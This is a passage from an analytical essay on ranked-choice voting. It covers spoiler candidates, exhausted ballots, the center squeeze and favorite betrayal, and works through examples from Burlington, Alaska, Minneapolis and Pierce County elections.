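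The ballots can't show how many people picked the wrong Sullivan by mistake. Some of the 43 percent who ranked neither leading candidate may have. But even if all of them had meant to vote for the senator, removing the teacher would have improved the senator's margin against Peltola by only about 1,500 votes.

Hutchinson concludes that RCV blunted the effect of the gamesmanship, but this election is poor evidence for that. The race was not nearly close enough for the teacher to have been a spoiler, even under plurality. Peltola led by more than twice the teacher's total and would have stayed ahead even if every vote for the teacher and Heikes had gone to the senator.

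Alaska's US House race in the same election did go to transfers. The Republican, Nick Begich, led the independent Bill Hill by 47.5 percent to 41.7 on first choices and won the final round by 51.35 percent to 48.65. Huang (2026), in *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections*, reports that 45 percent of the Democratic candidate's ballots passed to Hill and 6 percent to Begich. Libertarian ballots split more evenly, 34 percent to Hill and 29 percent to Begich. These voters could support a minor candidate and still help choose between the leaders, although many ranked neither leader. The transfers cut Begich's lead but didn't change who won.

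The dispute over the two Sullivans coincided with a vote on Ballot Measure 2, which would have restored party primaries and choose-one general elections. Political Wire's *Dirty Trick Hands Ranked-Choice Critics an Opening* (2026) suggested that the recruitment effort could affect the voting system more than the Senate race. But Alaskans rejected the measure by 54 percent to 46, after a similar attempt failed narrowly in 2024. The result can't be read simply as approval of RCV, because the measure would also have changed the primaries and repealed rules on disclosing political donations.

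### Ballots that drop out of the count

Suppose all of m's voters in the 49-48-3 example prefer M2 to M1, but 70 percent of their ballots list only m. Those ballots are exhausted when m is eliminated, so M2 gains just 0.9 points and M1 wins 49 to 48.9.

Striking m from the ballots doesn't change the result, so m is not a spoiler under the removal test. But if the voters who ranked only m would have voted for M2 in a two-way race, M2 would have won 51 to 49 without m. The proof about the first candidate eliminated applies only to the ballots as cast, and these ballots omit a preference that could have changed the winner.

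Exhausted ballots also mean that an RCV winner may not have a majority of everyone who voted. Graham-Squire and McCune studied 182 American RCV elections in which nobody had a majority of first choices. In 95 of them, the winner finished the final two-candidate round with less than half of all ballots cast. They call this a majoritarian failure. One example was Peltola's win in August 2022, with 48.4 percent. The other problems they looked for were much rarer.

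Some voters choose to rank only one or two candidates, while others run out of spaces. Minneapolis, for example, lets voters rank only three candidates, and 35 people ran for mayor there in 2013. Graham-Squire and McCune separated the elections in which a limit prevented voters from giving a complete ranking from those in which it did not:

| Could voters rank everyone? | Elections | Winner lacked a majority of all ballots | Lowest winning share |
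|---|---|---|---|
| No | 72 | 57 (79%) | 24.3% |
| Yes | 110 | 38 (35%) | 42.2% |

The lowest share was in a 2010 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, where fewer than a quarter of the voters helped elect the winner in the final round.

Limiting how many candidates voters can rank can bring back vote splitting. If a ballot allows three rankings, a voter who uses them all on minor candidates has no say in the rest of the count once all three are eliminated. If one of those candidates had not run, the voter might have ranked a leading candidate instead. Removing the minor candidate from the completed ballot doesn't recover that choice, because the voter never had room to record it.

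Graham-Squire and McCune suggest removing ranking limits or reducing the number of candidates, as Alaska does with its top-four primary. But neither change can make people rank candidates they don't want to rank. In six of the 13 Alaska elections in their data, the winner still lacked a majority of all ballots, though the lowest winning share was 47.2 percent. They note that if many voters are indifferent between the finalists, no voting method can produce a majority for either one.

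### How a low-placed candidate can still be a spoiler

A candidate who survives the first elimination can be a spoiler even with little chance of winning. In this example, 100 voters rank four candidates:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B | D |
| 27 | B | C | A | D |
| 17 | D | C | A | B |
| 16 | C | B | A | D |

C has the fewest first choices, so the count eliminates C and passes those 16 ballots to B. That leaves B with 43, A with 40 and D with 17. The count then eliminates D. D's voters all ranked C second, but C is already out, so their ballots go to A, who beats B 57 to 43.

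Without D, those 17 ballots rank C first. A then has 40 votes, C has 33 and B has 27. B is eliminated, B's ballots go to C, and C beats A 60 to 40.

D is therefore a spoiler, despite losing to every rival head-to-head by 83 to 17. D has one more first-choice vote than C, so C is eliminated before D's ballots can transfer to C. If just one of D's supporters had ranked C first, C would have won.

D's 17 percent is low, but a spoiler in a four-candidate race must have more than 12.5 percent of the first choices. Suppose a candidate is in third place with a share s, so the last-place candidate has less than s. If those two together had less than the second-place candidate, both would be eliminated first, and neither could be a spoiler. The second-place candidate must therefore have less than 2s, and the bottom three less than 4s between them. The bottom three must also have at least half the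 vote, because otherwise the leader would win with a majority. So s must be more than one-eighth. If nobody has a majority, a candidate in first or second place always has more than that.

Leaving ties aside, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 25 percent with three candidates and 6.25 percent with five. The minimum halves with each extra candidate, so a spoiler in a crowded RCV race can be much weaker than one in a race with three or four candidates.

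## How a strong candidate can still change a ranked-choice result

In a three-candidate RCV race, a spoiler must be the runner-up, who loses the final round, and must have more than a quarter of the first choices. The runner-up is a spoiler exactly when the third-place candidate, eliminated first, would have beaten the winner head-to-head.

### The runner-up rule

The first candidate eliminated is never a spoiler, so in a three-candidate race the third-place candidate can't be one. Removing the runner-up leaves a two-way race between the winner and the third-place candidate, and the result changes only if more ballots rank the third-place candidate higher.

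If the winner has a majority of first choices, nobody can beat the winner head-to-head, so there is no spoiler.

Miller also concludes that, because only the runner-up can be a spoiler in a three-candidate RCV race, two losers can't be spoilers for each other as they can under plurality. A Condorcet winner can't be a spoiler either, because the runner-up loses head-to-head to the RCV winner.

The flip condition for choose-one elections, s × (p − q) > w − c, also applies here, but s, c and w now stand for the first-choice votes for the runner-up, the third-place candidate and the winner, respectively. RCV ballots show the net lean, p − q, directly, at least for voters who rank more than one candidate.

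### Where strong spoilers come from

In the 100-voter example based on Burlington, the Democrat is politically between the Progressive, who wins, and the Republican, who finishes second. The Republican is a spoiler because the Democrat would have beaten the Progressive if the Republican had not run. All 37 Republican voters prefer the Democrat to the Progressive, but their second choices are never counted because the Republican stays in until the final round.

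A strong spoiler can also come from the loser's own side. The archived version of *The Spoiler Effect* has a second example with 100 voters:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Republican | Democrat | Progressive |
| 26 | Progressive | Democrat | Republican |
| 23 | Democrat | Progressive | Republican |
| 2 | Democrat | Republican | Progressive |

The Democrat has 25 first-choice votes, one fewer than the Progressive, and is eliminated first. Of those ballots, 23 pass to the Progressive and two to the Republican, who wins 51 to 49. Without the Progressive in the race, the Democrat would have received the Progressive's 26 votes and beaten the Republican 51 to 49. The Progressive is therefore the spoiler, and the 26 Progressive voters get their last choice.

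The two Democratic voters who rank the Republican second determine which rival is the spoiler. If they had ranked the Progressive second, the Progressive would have won the final round 51 to 49. The Republican would then have been the spoiler, because the Democrat beats the Progressive 74 to 26 head-to-head. In either case, the Democrat beats both rivals head-to-head but loses the RCV count.

*5 general voting pathologies*, a sequel to *A voting theory primer for rationalists*, shows how a weak candidate can become a spoiler under RCV by gaining support. It uses a simplified version of Florida in 2000 with 1,000 voters, where Bush has 490 first choices, Gore 489 and Nader 21. Nader is eliminated, and his transfers help Gore beat Bush 499 to 495.

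Now suppose that 300 of the voters who ranked Gore first and Nader second swap the two. They still prefer Gore to Bush, so Gore would still beat Bush 499 to 495 head-to-head. But Nader now has 321 first choices and Gore only 189. Gore is eliminated first, 100 of his ballots pass to Bush, and Bush beats Nader 590 to 410.

The winner changes from Gore to Bush once 235 voters have swapped Gore and Nader, which gives Nader 256 first choices and Gore 254. Further swaps can't make Nader the winner, because Bush would still beat him 590 to 410 even if all 389 voters with Gore first and Nader second had swapped. To win, Nader needs to gain support from Gore voters who prefer Bush to him, or from Bush's own voters.

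The Center for Election Science also points out, on an archived page, that a candidate with only two first-choice votes could be a spoiler under RCV in a race with millions of voters. This is true in principle, but it would take more than 20 candidates, because each extra candidate only halves the minimum share a spoiler needs. It isn't a realistic worry in a race with three or four candidates.

### The center squeeze

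The middle candidate in these examples loses because rivals on both sides take away first-choice votes. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. Left stands at 0.35, Middle at 0.50 and Right at 0.66.

Middle's nearest voters lie between 0.425 and 0.58, the halfway points to its two rivals. Middle therefore gets 15.5 percent of first choices, while Left gets 42.5 percent and Right gets 42 percent. Middle is eliminated, and its supporters divide at 0.505, halfway between Left and Right, so Left wins with 50.5 percent.

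Middle would have beaten Left by 57.5 to 42.5 and Right by 58 to 42. As the runner-up, Right is the spoiler. If Right had stood at 0.64, slightly closer to the center than Left, Right would have won with 50.5 percent and Left would have been the spoiler.

Middle can't avoid the center squeeze by moving between the two rivals. In this model, a candidate with one rival on each side gets a share of first choices equal to half the distance between those rivals, which is 15.5 percent here whether Middle stands at 0.40, 0.50 or 0.60. Since the last of three candidates must have less than a third of first choices, a center squeeze requires the two rivals to be less than two-thirds of the line apart.

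In *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* (2023), Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg prove a limit on how extreme an RCV winner can be. If voters are spread evenly along a political spectrum from 0 to 1 and at least one candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the winner also comes from that range, however many candidates run.

To see why, suppose only one candidate remains inside the range. Any rivals to the left and right are more than two-thirds of the line apart, so this candidate has more than a third of the vote. If the candidate is at the midpoint or to its left, anyone to the left of 1/6 has less than a third, so the count eliminates all of those rivals first. The inside candidate then has a majority, because it is closer to the center than anyone beyond 5/6. The mirror image of this argument applies to a candidate on the right.

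Tomlinson and colleagues show that under plurality, adding enough candidates in the right places can make a candidate at almost any position win. RCV offers some protection against this, so it favors moderates more than plurality does, even though it can eliminate the most moderate candidate.

But the range from 1/6 to 5/6 is wide. With candidates at 0.175, 0.50 and 0.83, the middle candidate gets 32.75 percent of first choices and is eliminated first. The candidate at 0.175 then wins, despite losing head-to-head to the middle candidate by about 66 percent to 34. A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner would choose the middle candidate.

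The guarantee also holds only when positions fall along a single line. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (2025) shows that it fails when voters are spread evenly over two or more dimensions, such as economic and social issues. Even on one line, Tomlinson and colleagues' result fails if too many voters are near the ends.

In *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024) used a large national survey to simulate elections in each state. They placed voters on a line by how strongly they identified with a party, then picked four voters at random to be the candidates. They assumed that everyone ranked all four from nearest to farthest, though real voters' rankings don't follow distance perfectly. RCV winners were typically much farther from the median voter than Condorcet winners were.

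McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, changed some of these assumptions. They placed voters by how liberal or conservative the voters called themselves, which put many more people in the middle, and also built a more polarized version. Most of the difference between the two kinds of winner disappeared when they made further changes, including letting some voters leave candidates off their ballots. A middle candidate needs second choices to win head-to-head, and a voter who ranks only one candidate doesn't provide any. The simple model helps explain a center squeeze, but it probably exaggerates how much difference the squeeze makes in practice.

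### Burlington and Alaska

The table below applies the runner-up rule to three real elections. Burlington and Minneapolis had more than three candidates, so their figures start when three remained. Those figures come from *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune and McCune, 2021). The Alaska figures come from Graham-Squire and McCune's study of 182 elections.

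| | Burlington mayor, 2009 | Alaska US House, August 2022 | Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | Kiss, 2,982 | Peltola, 75,799 | Worlobah, 2,879 |
| Runner-up | Wright, 3,297 | Palin, 58,974 | Arab, 3,236 |
| Third place | Montroll, 2,554 | Begich, 53,810 | Gordon, 2,800 |
| Runner-up's ballots with third place next | 1,513 | 34,078 | 908 |
| Runner-up's ballots with winner next | 495 | 3,659 | 756 |
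| Runner-up's ballots with neither | 1,289 | 21,237 | 1,572 |
| Net lean needed for a spoiler | 13% | 37% | 2.4% |
| Actual net lean | 31% | 52% | 4.7% |
| Third place against winner | 4,067 to 3,477 | 87,888 to 79,458 | 3,708 to 3,635 |

Slatky (2010), in *Why the Condorcet criterion is less important than it seems*, explains that Burlington's Progressives competed on equal terms with the Democrats and Republicans. Having three competitive parties made a strong spoiler more likely there than in most American cities. According to RCVis' *Burlington 2009 Mayoral Election*, Wright began with 2,951 first choices, Kiss with 2,585, Montroll with 2,063 and Dan Smith with 1,306.

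After Smith and the minor candidates were eliminated, Montroll was in last place, only 428 votes behind Kiss, and was eliminated next. Of Montroll's ballots, 1,332 went to Kiss, 767 to Wright, and 455 counted for neither. Kiss beat Wright in the final round, 4,314 to 4,064.

If we remove Wright instead, Montroll gains 1,513 votes and Kiss gains 495, which puts Montroll ahead by 590. Even if half of Wright's voters had stayed home and the rest had split in the same way, Montroll would still have beaten Kiss. Montroll would also have beaten Wright, by 4,597 to 3,668. Burlington's voters repealed RCV after the election.

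Burlington's election resembles the 100-voter example, but less neatly. Wright and the winner, Kiss, were on opposite sides of Montroll. Only 46 percent of Wright's voters ranked Montroll next, while all of the Republicans in the example ranked the middle candidate next. Another 39 percent of Wright's voters ranked neither Montroll nor Kiss.

Alaska's special election more closely resembles the example in which the spoiler and the loser are on the same side. Palin was more conservative than Begich, the other Republican. Begich finished 5,163 votes behind her and was eliminated first. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) uses the state's official results to report that 27,053 of Begich's ballots went to Palin, 15,467 went to Peltola and 11,290 ranked neither. Peltola then beat Palin 91,266 to 86,026.

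The count never used the second choices of Peltola's or Palin's voters. About 63 percent of Peltola's voters and 58 percent of Palin's ranked Begich second. The second choices of Palin's voters would have given Begich a majority over Peltola, and those of Peltola's voters would have given him a much larger majority over Palin, 101,217 to 63,618.

Published figures for Begich against Peltola differ. The text of Graham-Squire and McCune's study of 182 elections gives Begich 93,052 votes, but its table adds up to 87,888, with 53,810 people ranking him first and 34,078 ranking him second after Palin. Their earlier article on Alaska, which processes the ballots to match the official totals, has Begich winning 87,859 to 79,451, and Clelland got the same numbers. The small differences come from how analysts handle a few ambiguous ballots. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting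 Polls* (2026) also used the ballot records and found that Begich beat both rivals.

The same three candidates ran again that November, along with a Libertarian who received less than 2 percent. Palin again finished ahead of Begich, but Peltola had gained enough support to beat either of them head-to-head, so Palin was no longer a spoiler. A strong third candidate spoils an RCV election only if the candidate eliminated early would have beaten the winner head-to-head.

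Wright and Palin both had strong first-choice support, and Wright led the field, but each lost head-to-head to both rivals. The spoiler in any three-candidate center squeeze must lose both matchups. The spoiler is the runner-up, who loses the final round to the winner, and the eliminated candidate would have beaten either finalist head-to-head.

### A race with no Condorcet winner

The 2021 city council race in Ward 2 of Minneapolis also had a spoiler, but no candidate would have beaten every rival head-to-head. Robin Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 19 votes in the final round, 4,056 to 4,037, after Cam Gordon was eliminated. Gordon would have beaten Worlobah by 73 votes, but Arab would have beaten Gordon by about 225.

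Arab was a spoiler under the runner-up rule, since removing Arab makes Gordon the winner. It is hard to blame RCV for this, because when three candidates form such a cycle, the winner would lose to one of the others head-to-head. Any rule that lets the majority decide two-candidate races will therefore have a spoiler.

The case against Arab is also weaker than the case against Wright or Palin. Holliday and Pacuit object to a spoiler only if most voters prefer the defeated candidate to the spoiler, but most Minneapolis voters who ranked Arab or Gordon preferred Arab. It isn't clear who should have won. Gordon had the fewest votes when three candidates remained, but Worlobah, the winner, was ranked first or second on the fewest ballots. McCune and Wilson say that in a race like this, each candidate is likely to be the weakest by some measure.

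The cycle may not reflect what voters wanted, because five people ran and Minneapolis lets voters rank only three. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) notes that the cycle might have disappeared if voters could have ranked all five, which is quite plausible because some of the margins are so small. The paper describes the Oakland race, which also had a cycle, as a cleaner example because it didn't have this problem.

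### Which elections have spoilers under each rule

Miller classifies three-candidate elections by both the order of first choices and the head-to-head results. If A has the most first choices, B the second most and C the fewest, A wins under plurality and RCV eliminates C first.

| Head-to-head results | Spoiler under plurality | RCV winner | Spoiler under RCV | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats both rivals | None | A | None | Alaska, November 2022 |
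| B beats both, A beats C | C | B | None | Florida, 2000 |
| B beats both, C beats A | B and C | B | None | Typical vote splitting |
| C beats both, A beats B | B | A | B | Alaska, August 2022 |
| C beats both, B beats A | B and C | B | A | Burlington, 2009 |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | B | A | B | None given here |
| B beats A, A beats C, C beats B | C | B | A | Minneapolis Ward 2, final three |

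The top row combines two of Miller's eight types, which differ only in whether B beats C. The table leaves out ties. The Florida example relies on the earlier estimates of Nader voters' preferences.

RCV removes the spoiler effect when B is the Condorcet winner. These cases include weak spoilers like Nader and ordinary vote splitting between two candidates who could each beat the leader. RCV still leaves a spoiler when C is the Condorcet winner or when there is no Condorcet winner.

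In a three-candidate race, any set of ballots that produces a spoiler under RCV also produces one under plurality. If the candidate with the most first-choice votes would beat each rival head-to-head, that candidate wins under both rules, with no spoiler under either. Otherwise, there is a spoiler under plurality, whether or not there is one under RCV. In Alaska, Peltola would also have won under plurality, and Palin would still have been a spoiler. In Burlington, Wright would have won under plurality instead of Kiss, and both Kiss and Montroll would have been spoilers.

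This is a strong point in favor of RCV, but it doesn't carry over to races with four candidates. The following 100 ballots are a variation on the earlier four-candidate example:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B | D |
| 18 | B | C | A | D |
| 9 | B | A | C | D |
| 17 | D | C | A | B |
| 8 | C | B | A | D |
| 8 | C | A | B | D |

Under plurality, A wins with 40 votes and still wins if any one of the others drops out. A also wins under RCV, after C and then D are eliminated. But if D drops out, C gains 17 first choices, B is eliminated instead of C, and C beats A 51 to 49. D is therefore a spoiler under RCV, while no candidate is a spoiler under plurality.

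That comparison applies the removal test to one loser at a time. Removing B and D together would let C beat A under plurality as well. Still, the comparison shows that Miller's result depends on there being only three candidates.

### The core-support defense

Many supporters of RCV accept these head-to-head counts but deny that Montroll or Begich should have won. They argue that a winner needs core support, meaning enough voters who rank that candidate first. FairVote's essay *Why I Prefer IRV to Condorcet* argues that RCV stops candidates with "little core support" from spoiling elections and also prevents obscure candidates from winning as everybody's second choice.

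Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023) turn this into a formal criterion in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*. Two of the four authors worked for FairVote. A Condorcet rule compares each pair of candidates using every ballot. Their criterion leaves out voters who prefer a third candidate to both, if that candidate finished above the lower-placed member of the pair in the RCV count.

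In Alaska, Begich finished last, so the comparison between him and Peltola used only the ballots that ranked one of them first. Peltola won it 75,799 to 53,810. Palin's voters also ranked the other candidates, but those rankings weren't counted because Palin was strong enough to stay in the race after Begich was eliminated. His elimination meant that his voters' rankings of Peltola and Palin were counted in the final round.

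Hyman and colleagues defend this by appealing to freedom of association. Parties often choose their nominees without letting the other party's supporters take part, and RCV similarly keeps Peltola's voters from choosing between the two Republicans. It also keeps Palin's voters from choosing between Peltola and Begich, whom Hyman and colleagues present as the choice of people opposed to Trump. They also suggest that Begich's voters were more willing to support someone else, since 79 percent of them ranked a second candidate, compared with 69 percent of Peltola's and 64 percent of Palin's.

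The analogy with a party primary is weak because this election chose a representative for the whole state, not a candidate for a party to support. If Palin lost, her voters would be represented by either Peltola or Begich, and more than 37,000 of them stated a preference between the two. It is hard to see why giving weight to that preference would interfere with anyone's freedom of association. The ballots also can't show whether Begich's voters thought of themselves as an anti-Trump group, and Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that their argument relies on information outside the ballots.

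Hyman and colleagues also prove that RCV is the only rule that satisfies their criterion. But the criterion itself uses the RCV count to decide which candidates are strong enough for their supporters to lose their say. It clearly describes what RCV does, but someone who doubts that RCV picks the right winner has no independent reason to accept the criterion.

The worry about obscure winners is more reasonable. If a candidate had 3 percent of first choices and won because everybody else disliked the two leaders, many voters might feel that nobody had really chosen the winner. But neither Montroll nor Begich was obscure. Each had about 29 percent of the vote when three candidates remained, and Begich was less than three percentage points behind Palin.

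A low first-choice count is also a poor measure of how much voters like a candidate, because it depends on who else runs. In the evenly spread example, Middle gets 15.5 percent of first choices with both rivals in the race and 57.5 percent without Right, though nobody's opinion of Middle has changed. But a second-choice ranking can mean anything from strong approval to mild preference over someone the voter hates. Ranked ballots don't distinguish between these, so they can't show how much support Montroll or Begich had among voters who ranked them second.

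## When ranking your favorite first works against you

Under plurality, deciding whether to desert a favorite is fairly easy, because it depends mainly on which two candidates are leading. A Montana voter in 2026 who liked Bankhead best and Alme least could see from the later polls that Bodnar had the better chance of beating Alme.

Under RCV, the same voter could safely have ranked Bankhead first and Bodnar second. In a three-candidate race, ranking a favorite first is harmless if the favorite wins or finishes last. It can backfire if a second choice who could have won is eliminated first and the favorite then loses to the voter's last choice. In that case, the voter would have gotten a better result by ranking the second choice first.

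### The sincere favorite criterion

A voting rule meets the sincere favorite criterion if voters never need favorite betrayal to get the best result they can. A rule can meet the criterion even if voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their views of the other candidates, as long as they can keep their favorite on top.

Under RCV, ranking your favorite first can work against you. Bruenig's *Instant Runoff Voting and Strategic Voting* gives an example in which 35 percent of voters rank the Republican first, 33 percent the Green and 32 percent the Democrat. The Democrat is eliminated, the Democrat's supporters split evenly, and the Republican beats the Green 51 to 49. If one percent of voters switch their first choice from the Green to the Democrat, the Green is eliminated instead. The Democrat then beats the Republican 65 to 35, provided all the Green's remaining supporters rank the Democrat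 second.

In the original version, one in 33 Green voters could have kept the group's last choice from winning by ranking the Democrat first. They could not have done so while ranking the Green first, because a ballot counts for its top choice until that candidate is eliminated. The Green stayed in the race until the end, so the lower rankings on those ballots would never have been counted.

Abandoning a favorite makes sense only for voters who expect that candidate to reach the final round and lose it. Bruenig goes too far in concluding that voters have to do this once their favorite becomes competitive, because the example depends on how the Democrat's supporters divide. If 18 of their 32 points went to the Green instead of 16, the Green would beat the Republican 51 to 49, and Green supporters who ranked someone else first could make their favorite lose.

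RCV does remove the incentive for another common strategy, burying, in which voters try to help their favorite by ranking a strong rival lower than they really think the rival deserves. Burying can work under some other rules, but Green-Armytage (2013) points out in *Strategic Voting and Nomination* that it never works under RCV, because a ballot's ranking of the rival doesn't affect the count until everyone ranked higher on that ballot has been eliminated.

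### How many voters would have had to switch

Suppose the runner-up has r votes when three candidates remain and the third-place candidate has t. Each of the runner-up's supporters who ranks the third-place candidate first instead takes a vote from one and gives it to the other, closing the gap by two. The third-place candidate moves ahead once the number of switchers is more than

(r − t) / 2

If the runner-up is then in last place, the count eliminates the runner-up, and the former third-place candidate faces the winner.

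In Alaska's August 2022 special election, Palin led Begich by 5,164 votes. If 2,583 of Palin's supporters had ranked Begich first, he would have led her by two votes. Palin would then have been eliminated, and Begich would have beaten Peltola. Fewer than 8 percent of the 34,078 voters who ranked Palin, then Begich, then Peltola could therefore have elected their second choice instead of their third. Graham-Squire and McCune correctly write that 5,400 switchers would be enough, but that is more than twice the number needed.

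Those voters could even have done better by staying home. If between 5,165 and 8,429 of them had not voted, Palin would have finished behind Begich, who would still have had enough support to beat Peltola. Staying home takes more people than switching because each absence closes the gap between Palin and Begich by one vote instead of two.

In Burlington's 2009 mayoral race, Wright led Montroll by 743 votes when three candidates remained. Suppose 372 of the 1,513 voters who ranked Wright, then Montroll, then Kiss, about a quarter of them, had ranked Montroll above Wright. Montroll would have had 2,926 votes and Wright 2,925, with Kiss ahead of both on 2,982. Wright would have been eliminated, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss.

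These small numbers are easy to find once the ballots are available, but no single voter could have changed the result of either election. A Wright supporter who switched would have given up a first choice without affecting the result unless 371 others had done the same.

In a three-candidate RCV race where everyone ranks all the candidates, favorite betrayal can always work if there is a spoiler, because a majority of voters then prefer the third-place candidate to the winner. If everyone in that majority ranked the third-place candidate first, that candidate would win in the first round. Favorite betrayal can also work in an election with no spoiler.

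### When too many people switch

The 2008 election for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, is an example. When three candidates remained, Bunney had 118,690 votes, McCarthy had 92,208 and Goings had 77,417. After Goings was eliminated, McCarthy beat Bunney 136,346 to 132,292. The 27,661 voters who ranked Bunney first, Goings second and McCarthy third therefore got their last choice of the three.

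The next table shows what would have happened if some of them had ranked Goings first. It leaves out the two exact ties.

| Bunney voters who switch to Goings | Eliminated next | Final round | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,790 or fewer | Goings | McCarthy against Bunney | McCarthy |
| 14,792 to 26,481 | McCarthy | Goings against Bunney | Goings |
| 26,483 or more | Bunney | McCarthy against Goings | McCarthy |

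Goings would have beaten Bunney head-to-head but lost to McCarthy by 119,583 votes to 105,088, so Goings could win only if McCarthy was eliminated first. That required enough Bunney voters to switch to Goings to put Goings ahead of McCarthy, and enough to keep ranking Bunney first that Bunney also stayed ahead of McCarthy. Between about 53 and 96 percent of the 27,661 Bunney voters had to switch. If all of them had, Bunney would have been eliminated instead and McCarthy would have beaten Goings.

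Graham-Squire and McCune, who identified this case, give Goings 77,417 votes in their text, but the ballots in their table add up to 77,427. Using the table's total would lower the minimum number of switchers by ten.

Pierce County had no spoiler. McCarthy beat Bunney after Goings was eliminated, and would also have beaten Goings if Bunney had not run. This made McCarthy the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every rival head-to-head, but relatively weak first-choice support left the result vulnerable to insincere voting. Green-Armytage proves that if more than a third of voters rank a Condorcet winner first, RCV elects that candidate and no group can get a result it prefers by voting insincerely. McCarthy had only 32 percent when three candidates remained, so this guarantee did not apply.

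In the 2021 race in Ward 2 of Minneapolis, some voters who ranked Arab first could have elected Arab by ranking another candidate first. Worlobah won, but if 80 of the 908 voters who ranked Arab, then Gordon, then Worlobah had ranked Gordon first, Worlobah would have been one vote behind Gordon when three candidates remained and would have been eliminated. Arab would then have beaten Gordon, 4,244 to 4,179.

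Arab could have won this way only if no more than 112 supporters had switched. If 113 or more had, Gordon would have won instead. These voters would have preferred either result to Worlobah's victory, but it's hard to imagine a campaign asking at least 80 of its supporters, but no more than 112, to rank somebody else first.

Green-Armytage calls this a push-over strategy because it gives early support to a candidate the favorite can easily defeat later. *The probability of casting a pivotal vote in an Instant Runoff Voting election* (Baltz, 2022) uses the term "indirect pivotality" more broadly for cases where ranking one candidate causes another to win.

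### How often there is an opening

Graham-Squire and McCune looked for openings for favorite betrayal in 182 American RCV elections and report finding them in seven (3.8 percent). One sentence in their paper refers to six, but they list seven. The table combines their results with the smaller minimums calculated above for Burlington, Alaska and Minneapolis Ward 2.

| Election | Winner | Who could have won | Number of switchers | Would have beaten the winner head-to-head? |
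|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska US House, August 2022 | Peltola | Begich | 2,583 or more | Yes |
| Burlington mayor, 2009 | Kiss | Montroll | 372 or more | Yes |
| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 | Worlobah | Gordon | 113 or more | Yes |
| Pierce County executive, 2008 | McCarthy | Goings | 14,792 to 26,481 | No |
| Oakland mayor, 2010 | Quan | Kaplan | 2,400 would do | No |
| Berkeley District 2, 2016 | Davila | Armstrong-Temple | 130 would do | No |
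| Minneapolis Ward 3, 2017 | Fletcher | Bildsoe | 370 would do | No |

In each of the last four elections, the winner was the Condorcet winner, and the strategy would have failed if everyone who preferred the other candidate to the winner had joined in. The top three elections, 1.6 percent of the total, were the only ones in which any number of voters could safely have switched.

The 3.8 percent figure may also be slightly too high because it covers only elections that went beyond the first round. Graham-Squire and McCune estimate that at least 100 other RCV elections ended with a first-round majority, which leaves no opening for favorite betrayal. Adding 100 such elections to the 182 studied would lower the rate to about 2.5 percent. The figure may instead be slightly too low, because they adapted their search program from one that they say can miss cases.

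Real ballots also can't show whether voters have already gotten a better result by not ranking their favorite first. If enough Palin supporters had ranked Begich first in August 2022, the records would show an ordinary Begich victory. The 3.8 percent therefore counts opportunities that voters missed, assuming their ballots were sincere.

Simulations avoid this problem by starting from people's opinions of the candidates. Green-Armytage used surveys from American presidential election years between 1968 and 2008, in which people rated politicians from 0 to 100. Each set of three to six politicians became an imaginary election. The simulation then checked whether any losing candidate would win if every voter who preferred that candidate to the winner ranked that candidate first.

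| Candidates | Opening under plurality | Opening under RCV |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29.1% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 50.6% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 62.7% | 7.3% |
| 6 | 70.4% | 13.8% |

This test leaves out elections like Pierce County's, where only some of those voters should switch. When Green-Armytage counted every kind of strategic ranking, the RCV rate rose to 3.1 percent with three candidates and 22.1 percent with six, still far below the rate for plurality. Many of the imaginary contests involve politicians who would never have run against each other, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the gap between RCV and plurality. A model that placed voters and candidates at random in a four-dimensional space of political issues produced a similar gap.

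### What one voter can expect to gain

These counts measure how often a group could have changed the result if it had known how everyone else would vote. A real voter has to decide beforehand, without knowing whether enough others will switch.

Consider a voter who ranks Palin, Begich and Peltola in that order and is sure that Peltola will reach the final round. The choice between ranking Palin or Begich first matters only if those two are so close that one ballot decides which of them faces Peltola. Let a be Palin's chance of beating Peltola in that situation, and b be Begich's chance. If the voter values a Palin win at 1, a Begich win at v and a Peltola win at 0, ranking Begich first is better when

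b × v > a

Suppose Begich has a 70 percent chance against Peltola and the voter likes Begich half as much as Palin, so b × v is 0.35. The voter should rank Begich first if Palin's chance against Peltola is below 35 percent, and Palin first if it is higher. Someone who sees little difference between Begich and Peltola should rank Begich first only if Palin is almost certain to lose to Peltola.

Deciding whether to rank a favorite first is harder than deciding whether to vote for one under plurality, because the voter has to compare how the favorite and the second choice would each do in a final round that only one of them can reach. Polls often give better information about first choices than about hypothetical final rounds.

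Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki did a more general version of this calculation for about 220,000 people in 160 election surveys. They summarize the research in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?* on the *Journal of Politics* blog. For each person, they estimated how much the best ballot would improve the expected result compared with a sincere one. They did this under both rules, with different assumptions about how well voters could predict the result and how many others were voting strategically.

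When voters could predict the result fairly well and few others were strategic, the average gain from strategic voting was about five times as high under plurality as under RCV. The difference was larger when predictions were less precise or strategic voting was more common. It also remained when the voting rule could affect voters' preferences or the number of parties.

But Eggers and Nowacki also found that when predictions were precise and everyone else voted sincerely, more voters could gain from voting strategically under RCV than under plurality. The gains were smaller than under plurality, and the opportunities tended to disappear as predictions became less certain or other voters became more strategic.

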